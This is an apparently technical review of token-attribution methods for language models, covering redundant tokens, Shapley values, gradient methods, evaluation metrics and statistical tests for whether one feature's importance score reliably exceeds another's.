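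In long searches on the two-token example, A's share is 0.55 in half of the runs and close to 0 in the rest, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.27. B's share varies just as much, but the two shares always sum to 0.55 because one is close to 0 whenever the other is 0.55. Sarpong and Commey ask how to interpret each feature's separate distribution if an attribution is a joint distribution over all the features. For A and B, the separate distributions suggest great uncertainty about both tokens, although every run shows that one of the two is needed.

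This could also explain why the average Hit Ratio can be stable while individual token scores are not. The Hit Ratio adds up the scores of all the relevant tokens, so it doesn't change when some of the score shifts from one relevant token to another.

Grouping tokens helps only when the tokens that replace each other are in the same group. If token A is in the first paragraph and token B is in the last, the paragraph scores will vary between runs just as the token scores did. Choosing the groups after seeing which tokens replace each other would make the intervals look steadier than they are. It is safer to choose the groups beforehand, or to choose them using one set of restarts and compute the intervals from another.

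Joint shares still depend on the stopping point. In the example where A starts at 0.1 and B at −0.1, their joint share is about 0.55 after 50 steps and about 0.36 after 200, as it moves toward the equal split. Restarts with the same step limit would give nearly the same joint share, so an interval computed from restarts stopped at 50 steps would exclude the 200-step value, and vice versa.

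## What score should tokens get when they carry the same information?

When two tokens carry the same information, either one is enough for the output. A long search for attention biases may select one of them at random, as shown above. Deterministic methods also score such tokens differently from one another, even when each method calculates its score exactly.

In this example, a prompt has three tokens of interest, A, B and C. A and B might be two mentions of the same password. The probability of the answer is 0.6 if A, B or both are present, plus 0.3 if C is present, so the output is 0.9 with all three.

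### Five exact answers

Removing A leaves B, so the output stays at 0.9 and A's ablation score is 0. B's score is 0 for the same reason. Removing C lowers the output by 0.3. A's Shapley value is 0.3, because A adds 0.6 in the half of the orders where it is added before B and nothing in the other half. C always adds 0.3, so its Shapley value is also 0.3.

Gradients need a function that also covers partly present tokens. A smooth version is

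$$f(a,b,c) = 0.6\,\big[1-(1-a)(1-b)\big] + 0.3\,c ,$$

where 1 means present and 0 means absent. The gradient for $a$ is $0.6(1-b)$, which is 0 when B is fully present. Integrated gradients average this slope along the path from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$:

$$\int_0^1 0.6\,(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.3 .$$

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Single-token ablation | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
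| Integrated gradients | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Output with only this token present | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The results for the two gradient methods depend on the choice of smooth function. Replacing the square bracket with $\max(a,b)$ gives the same output for every combination of present and absent tokens, so the ablation and Shapley scores don't change. But at $(1.01, 1.00, 1)$, both the gradient and integrated gradients now assign about 0.6 to A and 0 to B.

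A LIME-style regression can give any score in between. If all masks have equal weight and keep each token with probability $q$, the coefficients of A and B are both $0.6(1-q)$, which is 0.3 when masks keep half the tokens and 0.06 when they keep 90%. C's coefficient is 0.3 in both cases.

### Necessary, sufficient or a share

Ablation measures whether a token is necessary when all the others are present, which suits an editor who wants to know whether deleting one sentence would change the model's answer. Running the model with only one token present measures whether that token is sufficient. This matters to a security auditor looking for every passage that could have revealed a password. The Shapley value divides the output among the tokens, so it could be used to split a payment among the sources of an answer.

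A share can mislead a reader who wants to know what is necessary for the output. If the prompt mentions the password ten times, each mention has a Shapley value of 0.06. C then ranks first with 0.3, although the ten mentions together total 0.6.

The Shapley value also can't distinguish redundant tokens from tokens that work only together. Suppose the 0.6 now requires both A and B:

| Condition for the 0.6 | Loss on removing A | Output from A alone | Shapley value of A |
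|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

This can be an advantage when the aim is only to find the relevant text. *TracLLM* (2025), a framework for tracing a model's output to texts in a long prompt, considers a game in which any one of the important texts produces the output and another in which all of them must be present. An important text contributes to the first game when it is added before the others and to the second when it is added after them, so its Shapley value is positive in both.

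Necessity and sufficiency can also be measured with yes-or-no outputs. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) tests necessity by changing only one feature, and sufficiency by fixing that feature while varying the others. If an output above 0.5 counts as "yes", A is sufficient but not necessary. C is neither, because the output is 0.6 without C and 0.3 with only C, so the yes-or-no version misses C's contribution. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) combines the two requirements into one problem and relates it to Shapley values.

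### Deletion tests when scores tie

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring tokens first and adds up the model's outputs after each removal. A lower sum is better. A, B and C all have a Shapley value of 0.3, so removing them in any order is equally correct, and the software has to break the tie, perhaps by position in the prompt.

| Order of removal | Outputs after each removal | Sum |
|---|---|---|
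| A, B, C | 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 1.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 1.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 1.5 |

The order A, C, B gets a worse result only because the second copy of the information stays in the prompt longer. In an insertion test, which starts from an empty prompt and where a higher sum is better, the same order gets a better result. Its outputs sum to 2.4, compared with 2.1 for the other two orders. Averaging over all six tied orders removes the effect of the tie-break and gives 1.3 for deletion and 2.2 for insertion.

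Two common measures for comparing attribution methods conflict in the same way. Shilpika and colleagues use both to evaluate their probabilistic score. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the top-scoring tokens, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens, and a small drop is good. Ranking A and B as the top two tokens gives better comprehensiveness than ranking A and C there (0.6 versus 0.3), but worse sufficiency (0.3 versus 0).

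Tests that remove the lowest-scoring tokens first also favour methods that give one copy of each piece of information a high score and any other copies a score near zero. In Zhang and colleagues' pruning test, such a method would leave more room for other useful tokens. This could partly explain ABO's large lead after heavy pruning, but the published results can't confirm it.

### What the Hit Ratio leaves out

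The Hit Ratio adds up the scores of all the relevant tokens, so it can't detect a wrong split among them. Suppose A, B and C are all relevant, and the irrelevant passage has a total score of 0.1. The Hit Ratio is 90% whether A, B and C score 0.3 each or 0.9, 0 and 0. A method that gave its whole score to a full stop in the system instructions would reach 100%.

The hidden-message prompts allow a stricter test. The password "Yin" occurs only once in the prompt, so the share of the total score that it receives would show whether a method found the source of the answer. It would not show how the score should be split among the other relevant words. The question repeats nine words of the message, including "password" and "Hagazin", and nobody knows in advance how much the model relies on each copy.

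One could test redundancy directly by inserting the same message twice. The two copies shouldn't necessarily get equal scores, because Zhang and colleagues found that models favour the first of several contradictory messages, and they may also rely more on the first of two identical ones. Ablation wouldn't settle this, since removing either copy could leave the answer unchanged. Raising the attention to each copy separately, or showing the model each copy alone, would give some evidence of whether it relies more on one.

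The Hit Ratio can also penalise scores that correctly measure whether each token is necessary. If the prompt states the password twice and either copy is enough, exact ablation gives both copies a score of 0. Rescaling the scores to sum to one then assigns the whole total to tokens with small effects elsewhere in the prompt.

### Networks trained on logical rules

When a simple logical rule sets the label, a researcher knows which inputs matter. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained small transformers and convolutional networks on 21 datasets built from AND, OR and XOR rules (XOR is true when exactly one input is true). Each dataset also contained irrelevant inputs, whose scores served as a reference level.

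They distinguish a minimal set of inputs, which is just enough to determine the label, from the maximal set of all inputs with relevant information. If A and B are both true, "A or B" has two minimal sets, one containing only A and the other only B. The maximal set contains both.

The table gives results for six of the 14 methods, using only networks that classified every test case correctly. The middle column is the share of cases in which a needed input scored below an irrelevant one. When inputs were redundant, only one of them had to score high for the case to pass. The last column is the share of all relevant inputs, including redundant ones, that scored below an irrelevant input. Feature permutation replaces an input's value with values from other cases.

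| Method | Cases with a needed input too low | Relevant inputs too low |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 22% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% | 26% |
| Feature permutation | 35% | 28% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% | 36% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% | 39% |
| Attention | 48% | 43% |

No method passed consistently. Many captured redundant information more easily than information spread over several inputs, as expected when a single high score is enough. Grad-CAM, however, had more difficulty with redundant information.

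These error rates may be too low, because Schwenke and Atzmueller kept negative scores, set them to zero or took absolute values, depending on which gave each method its best result on the measure in the middle column. On the other hand, the rates may be too high, because the rule describes the task and not necessarily the network. A network can label every case correctly while an irrelevant input still shifts its probabilities, and a faithful method should then give that input a score. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this limit.

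They prefer to remove low-scoring inputs first, because removing high-scoring ones first penalises a method that finds only a minimal set. In the example, such a method might score A and C highly and B at 0, which gives the deletion order whose sum is 1.5. But removing low-scoring inputs first has the opposite bias, so neither direction treats all correct rankings equally.

Retraining can also mislead because the pattern of masks can reveal something about the label, so a network can do well even if the masks hide inputs it needed. Schwenke and Atzmueller masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant one, then trained new networks on the masked data. On average, the new networks were 22 to 54 percentage points more accurate than the visible inputs logically allowed, depending on the attribution method. Educated guessing could explain much of this gap, but the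 remaining 4 to 21 points came from the pattern of masks.

### Tokens that should score alike

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested attribution methods on a task that no token could help solve. They fine-tuned two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, so many tokens in each sequence differed only in position. Another mixed the words "table" and "the" with full stops, and a third used distinct punctuation marks in random order.

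The models did no better than chance, as expected. For each of six attribution methods, Kamp and colleagues recorded the position and type of the top-scoring token in 1,000 test sequences. They compared the resulting distributions using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. This gave them three measures:

- Bias-agg is the distance between a method's results, pooled over ten training runs, and an even distribution over positions or token types.
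- Bias-cons is the average distance between training runs, so it shows how much the preference depends on the random seed.
- Bias-attr is the average distance between one method's pooled results and those of the other methods.

On the full stops and commas, the plain gradient was strongly biased toward certain positions, with a Bias-agg of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT. For ModernBERT, it often picked the first token. Integrated gradients had a much weaker position bias, at 0.11 and 0.16. Averaged over the methods, ModernBERT's position bias was no stronger than BERT's on any dataset, but its bias toward particular token types was stronger on all three.

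Even with random labels, fine-tuning could leave a network more sensitive to the first token than to others, and a correct explanation would show that. Kamp and colleagues accept that Bias-agg mixes the model's bias with the method's. Since the methods were applied to the same networks, the large gap between the plain gradient and integrated gradients must come partly from the methods.

The method that differed most from the others also had the highest Bias-agg for position in all six combinations of model and dataset. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an unusual explanation may be less reliable. But in the A-or-B example, an ablation score would look unusual among several Shapley estimates even though it is correct.

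Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal the gradient's preferences. On the dataset of distinct punctuation marks, both measures stayed between −0.07 and 0.01 for every method, because removing or keeping a single token hardly changed the prediction. (The paper's text swaps the descriptions of the two measures, but its formulas follow the usual definitions.)

A follow-up experiment comes closer to the A-or-B case. Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences that each described a cause and its effect, and trained the models to recognise such texts. Any one of the sentences would probably be enough to determine the label. They presented each set of three in all six orders, so a method that always picked the same sentence would pick each position a third of the time.

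Both models now classified almost every text correctly. The explanations for BERT slightly favoured the last sentence. For ModernBERT on the causal texts, Bias-agg was 0.11 for a version of SHAP and 0.01 for LIME.

This test detects a preference for a position, but it doesn't check whether equally useful sentences get equal scores. A method could give one sentence the entire score and the other two nothing, and still pass if the order didn't affect which sentence it chose. A method that chose a sentence at random would also pass.

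### A token that the rest of the prompt predicts

The denominator of the probabilistic score that Shilpika and colleagues propose averages over possible replacements for a token, including the original one. This limits how high the score can be. If the other prompt tokens give the original token a probability of $q$, the average is at least $q\,p(y\mid x)$, so

$$\text{score of token } i \;\le\; \log\frac{1}{q} .$$

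In "The capital of the United States of America is", the model might give "States" a probability of 0.99 based on the other tokens. It follows from the published formula that the score of "States" then can't exceed 0.01, even if deleting the word would considerably lower the probability of "Washington". The score measures what a token adds to what the other tokens already imply, so a predictable token scores close to zero. If a password appears twice in the prompt, each copy makes the other predictable, and both may score near zero.

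The entropy of the replacement distribution helps interpret a score near zero. If the entropy is low, the context almost determines the token, but if it is high, Shilpika and colleagues call the token noise, because the context doesn't imply it and the response hardly depends on it. They tested eight models on seven prompts and found that scores near zero usually came with low entropy, except in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. They interpret frequent noise tokens as a sign that training had not converged well.

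Redundancy can produce the same pattern in a well-trained model. In the review "The acting was superb and the music was wonderful", either adjective may be enough for the response "positive". Many words could replace "superb", so its entropy is high. Its score is near zero because "wonderful" keeps the response probable without it. "Superb" would therefore look like noise, although removing both adjectives would change the response.

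Averaging out both adjectives together would show this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, however, a full sum over pairs has ten billion terms. Even the sum for single tokens takes a lot of computation. Shilpika and colleagues suggest restricting it to the most probable replacements, and a version for pairs would need a similar shortcut.

### Scoring groups and pairs

If the redundant tokens are known, the simplest remedy is to score them as a group. Removing A and B together lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3, so the group scores 0.6 and C scores 0.3. AtMan can optionally suppress similar tokens together, but this can miss tokens that support the same answer in different words.

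Removing pairs can reveal redundancy without a list of groups. With $N$ for the full prompt, the interaction between two tokens is

$$I_{AB} = f(N) - f(N\setminus A) - f(N\setminus B) + f(N\setminus\{A,B\}) .$$

For A and B, the interaction is $0.9-0.9-0.9+0.3=-0.6$. If the 0.6 increase required both tokens, the interaction would be $0.9-0.3-0.3+0.3=0.6$. A negative interaction therefore indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates tokens that work together. For A and C it is 0, because their effects add up. Reporting the interaction beside the Shapley values would separate the case where A and B are redundant from the case where both are required, since the Shapley values are the same in both.

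An interaction combines four outputs. If each is an average over random replacements with a standard error of 0.04, and the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 0.08. Testing all 4,950 pairs of tokens in a 100-token prompt also takes 5,051 forward passes, compared with 101 for single tokens. Testing all pairs of 20 sentences takes 211.

Schwenke and Atzmueller also argue for interaction scores. They built simple classifiers that added up the average scores of single input values, or of pairs of values, and checked how well these reproduced the networks' outputs. The classifiers that used pairs did better for all 14 scoring methods. With attention scores, for example, agreement rose from 60% to 76%. But for ten of the methods, they made the pair scores by copying single-input scores, so the improvement came from recording which values occurred together. SHAP-IQ,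 which estimates interactions directly, improved from 53% to 61%.

Removing copies in pairs doesn't reveal redundancy when there are three copies. The third copy always remains, so all four outputs in the formula are 0.9 and the interaction is 0. One can instead start with only the instructions and the question, then add two copies separately and together. If each copy alone raises the output by 0.6 and both together also raise it by 0.6, the interaction is −0.6, however many other copies the full prompt contains. This shows that the copies can replace each other in the short prompt, but they may not be able to in the full one.

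## When is one token's score reliably higher than another's?

Redundant tokens can have exactly equal scores, so ranking one above another is arbitrary. More often, two scores differ slightly, and a reader needs to know whether the difference would persist if the attribution were rerun.

Suppose a method estimates scores of 0.30 for "France", 0.28 for "capital" and 0.10 for "is". The estimates are independent, and each has a standard error of 0.03. The standard error of the gap between two scores is $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.03^2}\approx 0.042$. A gap is significant at the 5% level if $z$, the gap divided by its standard error, exceeds 1.96.

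| Pair | Gap | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| "France" and "capital" | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| "capital" and "is" | 0.18 | 4.24 |
| "France" and "is" | 0.20 | 4.71 |

The token "is" clearly ranks third, but we can't tell from the data whether "France" or "capital" ranks higher. The estimated rank-sets are 1–2 for both "France" and "capital", and 3 for "is".

More samples would help if the gap is real. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give the number of draws each feature needs:

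$$n' = \left(\frac{1.96}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2 (s_i^2+s_j^2),$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of a single draw. If the standard errors of 0.03 come from 100 draws with $s=0.3$, separating "France" from "capital" takes about 1,730 draws per token, or 17 times as many. Even then, a true gap of 0.02 has only an even chance of passing the test. For an 80% chance, the factor is 35. If the true gap is 0.002, the formula gives about 173,000 draws.

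### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

Two scores can differ reliably even if their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so treating any overlap as a tie is too strict. When the standard errors are equal, the intervals stop overlapping only once the gap between the scores exceeds 3.92 standard errors, but the test of the difference requires only 2.77 if the estimates are independent. Suppose a fourth token, "The", scores 0.20, also with a standard error of 0.03. Its interval, 0.14 to 0.26, overlaps the one for "France", 0.24 to 0.36. But the gap has a $z$ of 2.36, so "France" ranks reliably higher.

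Estimates from the same perturbations are rarely independent. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{s_i^2+s_j^2-2\rho\, s_i s_j},$$

with $s_i$ and $s_j$ now standing for the standard errors of the two scores. A correlation of 0.95 would reduce it from 0.042 to 0.009, and the gap between "France" and "capital" would pass with a $z$ of 2.1. A correlation of −0.5 would increase it to 0.052, and the gap between "France" and "The" would no longer pass.

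Redundant tokens are an extreme case. In the example with A, B and C, whichever of A and B comes first in an order gets the whole 0.6, so their errors have a correlation of −1 when both scores come from the same orders. Their Shapley values are equal, but a test that assumed independence would give a false positive in about 17% of cases instead of 5%.

The solution is to calculate the difference between the two scores within each order and then average the differences, because their spread already reflects the correlation. For a Bayesian surrogate, the covariances are in the same matrix as the coefficients' variances.

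### Intervals for ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, apply paired differences to all features at once. They rank global scores, such as the average absolute SHAP value of a feature, which describe a model's average behaviour over many inputs. They estimate the ranking that an infinite sample of inputs would give for the same model, so the uncertainty comes from which inputs were sampled. They calculate the SHAP values exactly, so perturbations add no error.

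If $\Phi_j$ is the true global score of feature $j$ and there are $p$ features, its rank-set runs from

$$1+\#\{k:\Phi_k>\Phi_j\}\quad\text{to}\quad p-\#\{k:\Phi_k<\Phi_j\}.$$

Rank 1 here is the most important feature, although Neuhof and Benjamini count from the least important. True scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 have the rank-sets 1, 2–3, 2–3 and 4. More data will not narrow the range 2–3, because the two features have the same true score.

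Estimating the rank-sets takes two one-sided paired t-tests for every pair of features, one in each direction. With so many tests, some would come out significant by chance, so the p-values are adjusted. Holm's procedure multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. An alternative, Min-P, uses resampling to account for the dependence between tests. A feature's interval then starts at 1 plus the number of features significantly above it and ends at $p$ minus the number significantly below it.

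At the 95% level, all the intervals simultaneously contain their rank-sets with a probability of at least 95%. Simultaneous coverage matters because readers pick out the top features after seeing the results. The set of all features whose intervals reach rank $K$ or better contains the true top $K$ with the same probability, but it may have more than $K$ members. In the three-token example, the top-1 set contains both "France" and "capital".

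The table shows the result for a model that predicts bicycle rentals, using 50 records and a 90% level.

| Feature | Average absolute SHAP value | Interval for the rank |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3–4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 3–5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 4–5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 7 |

Neuhof and Benjamini simulated 486 combinations of sample size, noise, correlation and number of features, with a target coverage of 90%. A simple bootstrap of the ranks did not always reach that target. Their method covered all the rank-sets in almost 100% of cases, so its intervals are wider than they need to be. When the scores were correlated, the paired tests gave shorter intervals than ICRanks, an earlier method that assumes independence.

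Coverage was very poor in one experiment where the SHAP values had very long tails. With 100 inputs, the intervals covered every rank-set in only 8% of runs with Holm's procedure and 63% with Min-P. With 3,000 inputs, coverage fell to 1% and 14%. Neuhof and Benjamini attribute this to rare, very large values and recommend a more robust test. But a t-test usually improves with more data, so the tails may not fully explain the failure. A robust test that compares medians or trimmed averages would also rank features by those quantities instead of by their means.

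One could apply the method to a single prompt by using random token orders in place of inputs, since each order gives one contribution per token. This follows from the construction, but Neuhof and Benjamini don't test it. Long tails would also be a risk here for tokens that matter only in rare orders.

### Gaps too small to matter

Neuhof and Benjamini mention that a user may want an indifference level, a gap below which two features count as tied, but they don't develop the idea. The following is a derivation. With an indifference level $\delta$, a token ranks above another only if its true score is higher by more than $\delta$, so the test uses

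$$z = \frac{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j-\delta}{\text{standard error of the gap}} .$$

For $\delta=0.05$, the gap between "capital" and "is" has a $z$ of 3.06 and still passes.

An indifference level also makes it possible to establish a tie, which many users find more useful than knowing which token scores higher. The 90% interval for the gap between "France" and "capital" runs from −0.05 to 0.09, which neither separates the two scores nor shows that they are equal. They count as practically tied once the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. If the estimated gap stays at 0.02, establishing the tie takes about 5.4 times as many samples, compared with 17 times as many to show that "France" is higher.

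Under this kind of tie, two tokens can each tie with a third but not with each other. For example, if three tokens have true scores of 0.30, 0.26 and 0.22, the second is tied with both of the others, but the first ranks above the third. Their rank-sets are 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3.

The choice of $\delta$ matters for long prompts because most tokens have very little effect. In a dataset with 118 features, Neuhof and Benjamini found 31 with an importance of exactly zero, and each of these got a rank interval from 88 to 118. They suggest removing irrelevant features before ranking the rest. Choosing which features to remove should use separate data, because selecting and testing on the same scores can make the remaining intervals too narrow.

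### Verifying only the top K

Goldwasser and Hooker start from the fact that users often need only the top of the ranking. Their tests apply to global scores and to the scores for one input, where the error comes from random perturbations.

The first test is whether the highest-scoring feature really has the highest true score. It is compared with every other feature separately, and it is verified only if the largest p-value falls below the significance threshold. This needs no correction for the number of features, because a feature can be wrongly verified only if it passes the comparison with the feature that is truly best, and the chance of that is at most the error rate of a single comparison.

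However, the top-ranked feature was chosen using the same data, so each p-value is conditional on that feature having ranked first. When the standard errors are equal, this test is the same as the ordinary two-sided test against the runner-up. For "France" and "capital", the p-value is 0.64, so the test does not verify that the top-ranked feature has the higher score.

If the top-ranked feature passes, the procedure tests the second-ranked feature against every feature below it, and so on until a test fails. With a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, all the ranks it verifies are correct. A second procedure fixes $K$ in advance and checks only whether the right features are in the top $K$, in any order. In the example, the first procedure verifies no ranks, but the second confirms that "France" and "capital" are the top two features.

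The guarantee assumes that the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known variances. Independence holds if the method draws separate subsets for each feature. For a prompt of 100 tokens, this takes about twice as many forward passes as reusing each random order for all tokens, but reusing them can create the negative correlation seen with redundant tokens. Goldwasser and Hooker considered a version that allows for correlation, but it needs another strong assumption that nobody can check.

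The tests used small neural networks for five tabular datasets, with 30 inputs per dataset and 50 repetitions per input. The reference was the most common ranking across repetitions. For Shapley estimates, the highest error rate for any input was 4% at $\alpha=0.05$, 8% at $\alpha=0.1$ and 12% at $\alpha=0.2$. These rates support the method, although KernelSHAP's scores are correlated. However, runs that verified nothing counted as correct. At $\alpha=0.05$ on German Credit, the procedure failed to verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

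Sampling until a ranking passes the test inflates the error rate, because the test is repeated. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. StableSHAP discards the draws for any two features it fails to separate and resamples both with the sample size from the formula for $n'$. SPRT-SHAP keeps all its draws and uses a stricter test that remains valid no matter when sampling stops.

StableSHAP's highest error rates were 10% at $\alpha=0.1$ and 20% at $\alpha=0.2$, both at the limit. SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors, but at $\alpha=0.1$ it could not reliably verify the order of the top five on any dataset. The results include only inputs for which the algorithm succeeded in at least 90% of runs, so they provide little evidence about near-ties.

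For near-ties, an approximate answer may be better because it lets sampling end when two scores are practically equal. A method by Kariyappa and colleagues accepts a wrong feature in the top $K$ if its score is within $\epsilon$ of the right ones. Goldwasser and Hooker criticise the method for this, but any indifference level allows the same error.

### How much power do the corrections cost?

Goldwasser and Hooker argue that adjusting for all pairs drastically reduces the power of Neuhof and Benjamini's method, because it inflates the p-values by a factor that grows with the square of the number of features. Neuhof and Benjamini report that the number of features had almost no effect on the relative length of their intervals.

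Comparing every pair among 100 tokens takes 9,900 one-sided tests. At the 95% level, Holm's procedure requires a $z$ of about 4.3 to 4.4 to separate a pair, compared with about 2.4 for the first of six tests among three tokens. The correction multiplies p-values by thousands, but the required gap is less than twice as large as with three tokens.

For someone who only wants to identify the highest-scoring token, Goldwasser and Hooker's test requires a much smaller lead than Holm's procedure. With 100 tokens and standard errors of 0.03, the required lead is 0.08 under their test and more than 0.18 under Holm's procedure, which would need roughly five times as many draws to detect a lead of 0.08. On German Credit, their method tended to verify more top ranks than Holm's procedure, but the median number was higher only at $\alpha=0.2$. They did not compare it with Min-P, which is somewhat more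 powerful than Holm's procedure when the scores are correlated.

The extra power comes from asking a narrower question. Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals show that "is" ranks third even though the order of the two tokens above it is unknown. Goldwasser and Hooker's ranking procedure would stop before reaching "is".

### Leaving some tokens unranked

Rank intervals lose some of what the tests establish. In the bicycle data, the intervals for temperature (3–4) and month (4–5) both include rank 4, even though the test found a difference between the two features. A partial order keeps every comparison the tests establish and leaves the other pairs unranked. Here, it would place temperature above month and leave working day unranked relative to both.

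Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, use partial orders for disagreement between models. They consider every model $h$ whose training loss $\hat L(h)$ is at most $\epsilon$, a collection known as the Rashomon set. Feature $i$ ranks below feature $j$ only if all of these models agree:

$$|\phi_i(h,x)| \le |\phi_j(h,x)| \quad\text{for every } h \text{ with } \hat L(h)\le\epsilon .$$

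They leave out any feature whose score is positive in some models and negative in others.

In their introductory example, the outcome depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the same way, less on $x_3$ and not at all on $x_4$. They trained five small networks and explained a prediction at a point where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal. The average SHAP scores were 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, which wrongly suggests that $x_2$ matters more. One of the five networks reversed this order, and it had the second-lowest test error. The partial order puts $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, doesn't rank them against each other, and omits $x_4$.

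A larger tolerance $\epsilon$ admits more models and leaves fewer comparisons. Laberge and colleagues plot the share of comparisons that remain and choose a value at a bend in the curve, so that their conclusions would still hold if they allowed slightly more error. For house prices between about \$50,000 and \$500,000, they allowed \$200 of error beyond that of the best model. The models' predictions for the cheapest house still ranged from \$40,000 to \$83,000. In the best model, the house's lack of a garage seemed to lower its price, but some other models gave the opposite sign, so the method excluded that feature.

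Laberge and colleagues can check the entire Rashomon set for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks. For networks, one can only check a sample, and adding a network to the sample can remove comparisons from the partial order but never add them. If each network independently has a 10% chance of reversing a pair, five networks all give the usual order 59% of the time, and 30 networks only 4% of the time. A partial order from an ensemble is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of networks. Two unranked features are not necessarily equally important, since each may be far more important than the other in some of the models.

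### Comparing rankings when most tokens barely matter

Researchers often evaluate an attribution method by comparing its ranking of tokens with a reference ranking. Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks. Kendall's tau counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Tau-b corrects for ties by dividing by a smaller number. Top-$K$ overlap is the fraction of one ranking's top $K$ tokens that are also in the other's top $K$.

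In a hypothetical prompt of 100 tokens, five have clearly different effects and 95 have none. A method ranks the five at the top in the right order. The table gives its expected results when the other 95 scores are exactly zero and when they are tiny random numbers. The overlap calculation breaks ties at random.

| The 95 irrelevant tokens | Spearman | Tau, uncorrected | Tau-b | Top-5 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
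|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order in both rankings | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Tied in the reference only | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Tied in both rankings | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |

The method correctly orders every pair of tokens that has a correct order, yet its Spearman correlation can range from 0.14 to 1. Uncorrected tau stays at 0.10 because 4,465 of the 4,950 pairs have no correct order. Top-5 overlap gives a sensible result only because $K$ happens to equal the number of tokens that matter.

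Tie correction can also raise the tau-b of a method that leaves tokens out. For example, a method that gives a score to the most important token and zero to the other 99 has a tau-b of 0.45 against the tied reference, compared with 0.31 for a method that orders all five correctly and adds tiny noise to the rest.

Noise in the reference similarly lowers a method's measured agreement with it when the effects are small but real. Suppose the true scores of "France", "capital" and "is" are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.10, and the reference estimates them with standard errors of 0.03. The reference will rank "capital" above "France" 32% of the time, and a method with perfect scores will then get a tau of 0.33 and a Spearman correlation of 0.5. For a larger set of tokens whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, the same errors would limit a perfect method's Pearson correlation with the reference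 to about 0.32.

One can estimate this limit by computing the reference twice from independent samples. If the two versions have a correlation of $r$, a perfect method would have a correlation of about $\sqrt r$ with either one. When $r=0.1$, the limit is about 0.32, so a method that scores 0.3 is close to it.

### Predicting random ablations

Researchers can evaluate scores without a reference ranking of tokens by measuring how well the scores predict what happens when random parts of the prompt are missing. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which fits a sparse linear surrogate to a language model's use of its context, does this with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a measure adopted from research on training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use the LDS to evaluate AT2, the method based on learned weights for attention heads.

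The procedure draws random ablations $v_1,\dots,v_m$, where $v_{k,i}$ is 1 if source $i$ (a token or sentence) remains, and records the probability $f(v_k)$ of the original response. The predicted effect is the sum of the scores $\tau_i$ of the remaining sources. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the two lists:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\Big(\big\{f(v_k)\big\}_k,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_i \tau_i v_{k,i}\big\}_k\Big).$$

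It ranks ablations instead of tokens, so swapping two nearly equal scores has little effect. The table shows this for the three tokens with true effects of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.10, assuming the effects are additive and using all eight possible ablations.

| Scores for "France", "capital", "is" | Spearman over tokens | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.10, 0.28, 0.30 | −1 | 0.81 |
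| Equal scores | undefined | 0.95 |

The LDS does not penalize the harmless exchange in the first row, but it is also 0.81 for a completely reversed ranking and 0.95 when all scores are equal. Equal scores amount to counting the remaining tokens, which predicts the output well when every token helps. If only five of 100 tokens mattered, all equally, equal scores would have an LDS of about 0.2. An LDS is therefore hard to judge without the result for equal scores on the same prompts.

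Small errors also add up across the many scores in a long prompt. Suppose each of the five important tokens has an effect of 0.1 and all 100 scores have errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The LDS would fall to about 0.6, even though the important tokens would still mostly rank near the top. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a few sources matter for a typical statement, so ContextCite uses a penalty that sets most scores to exactly zero. This probably helps its LDS, since a score of zero adds no noise to the sum.

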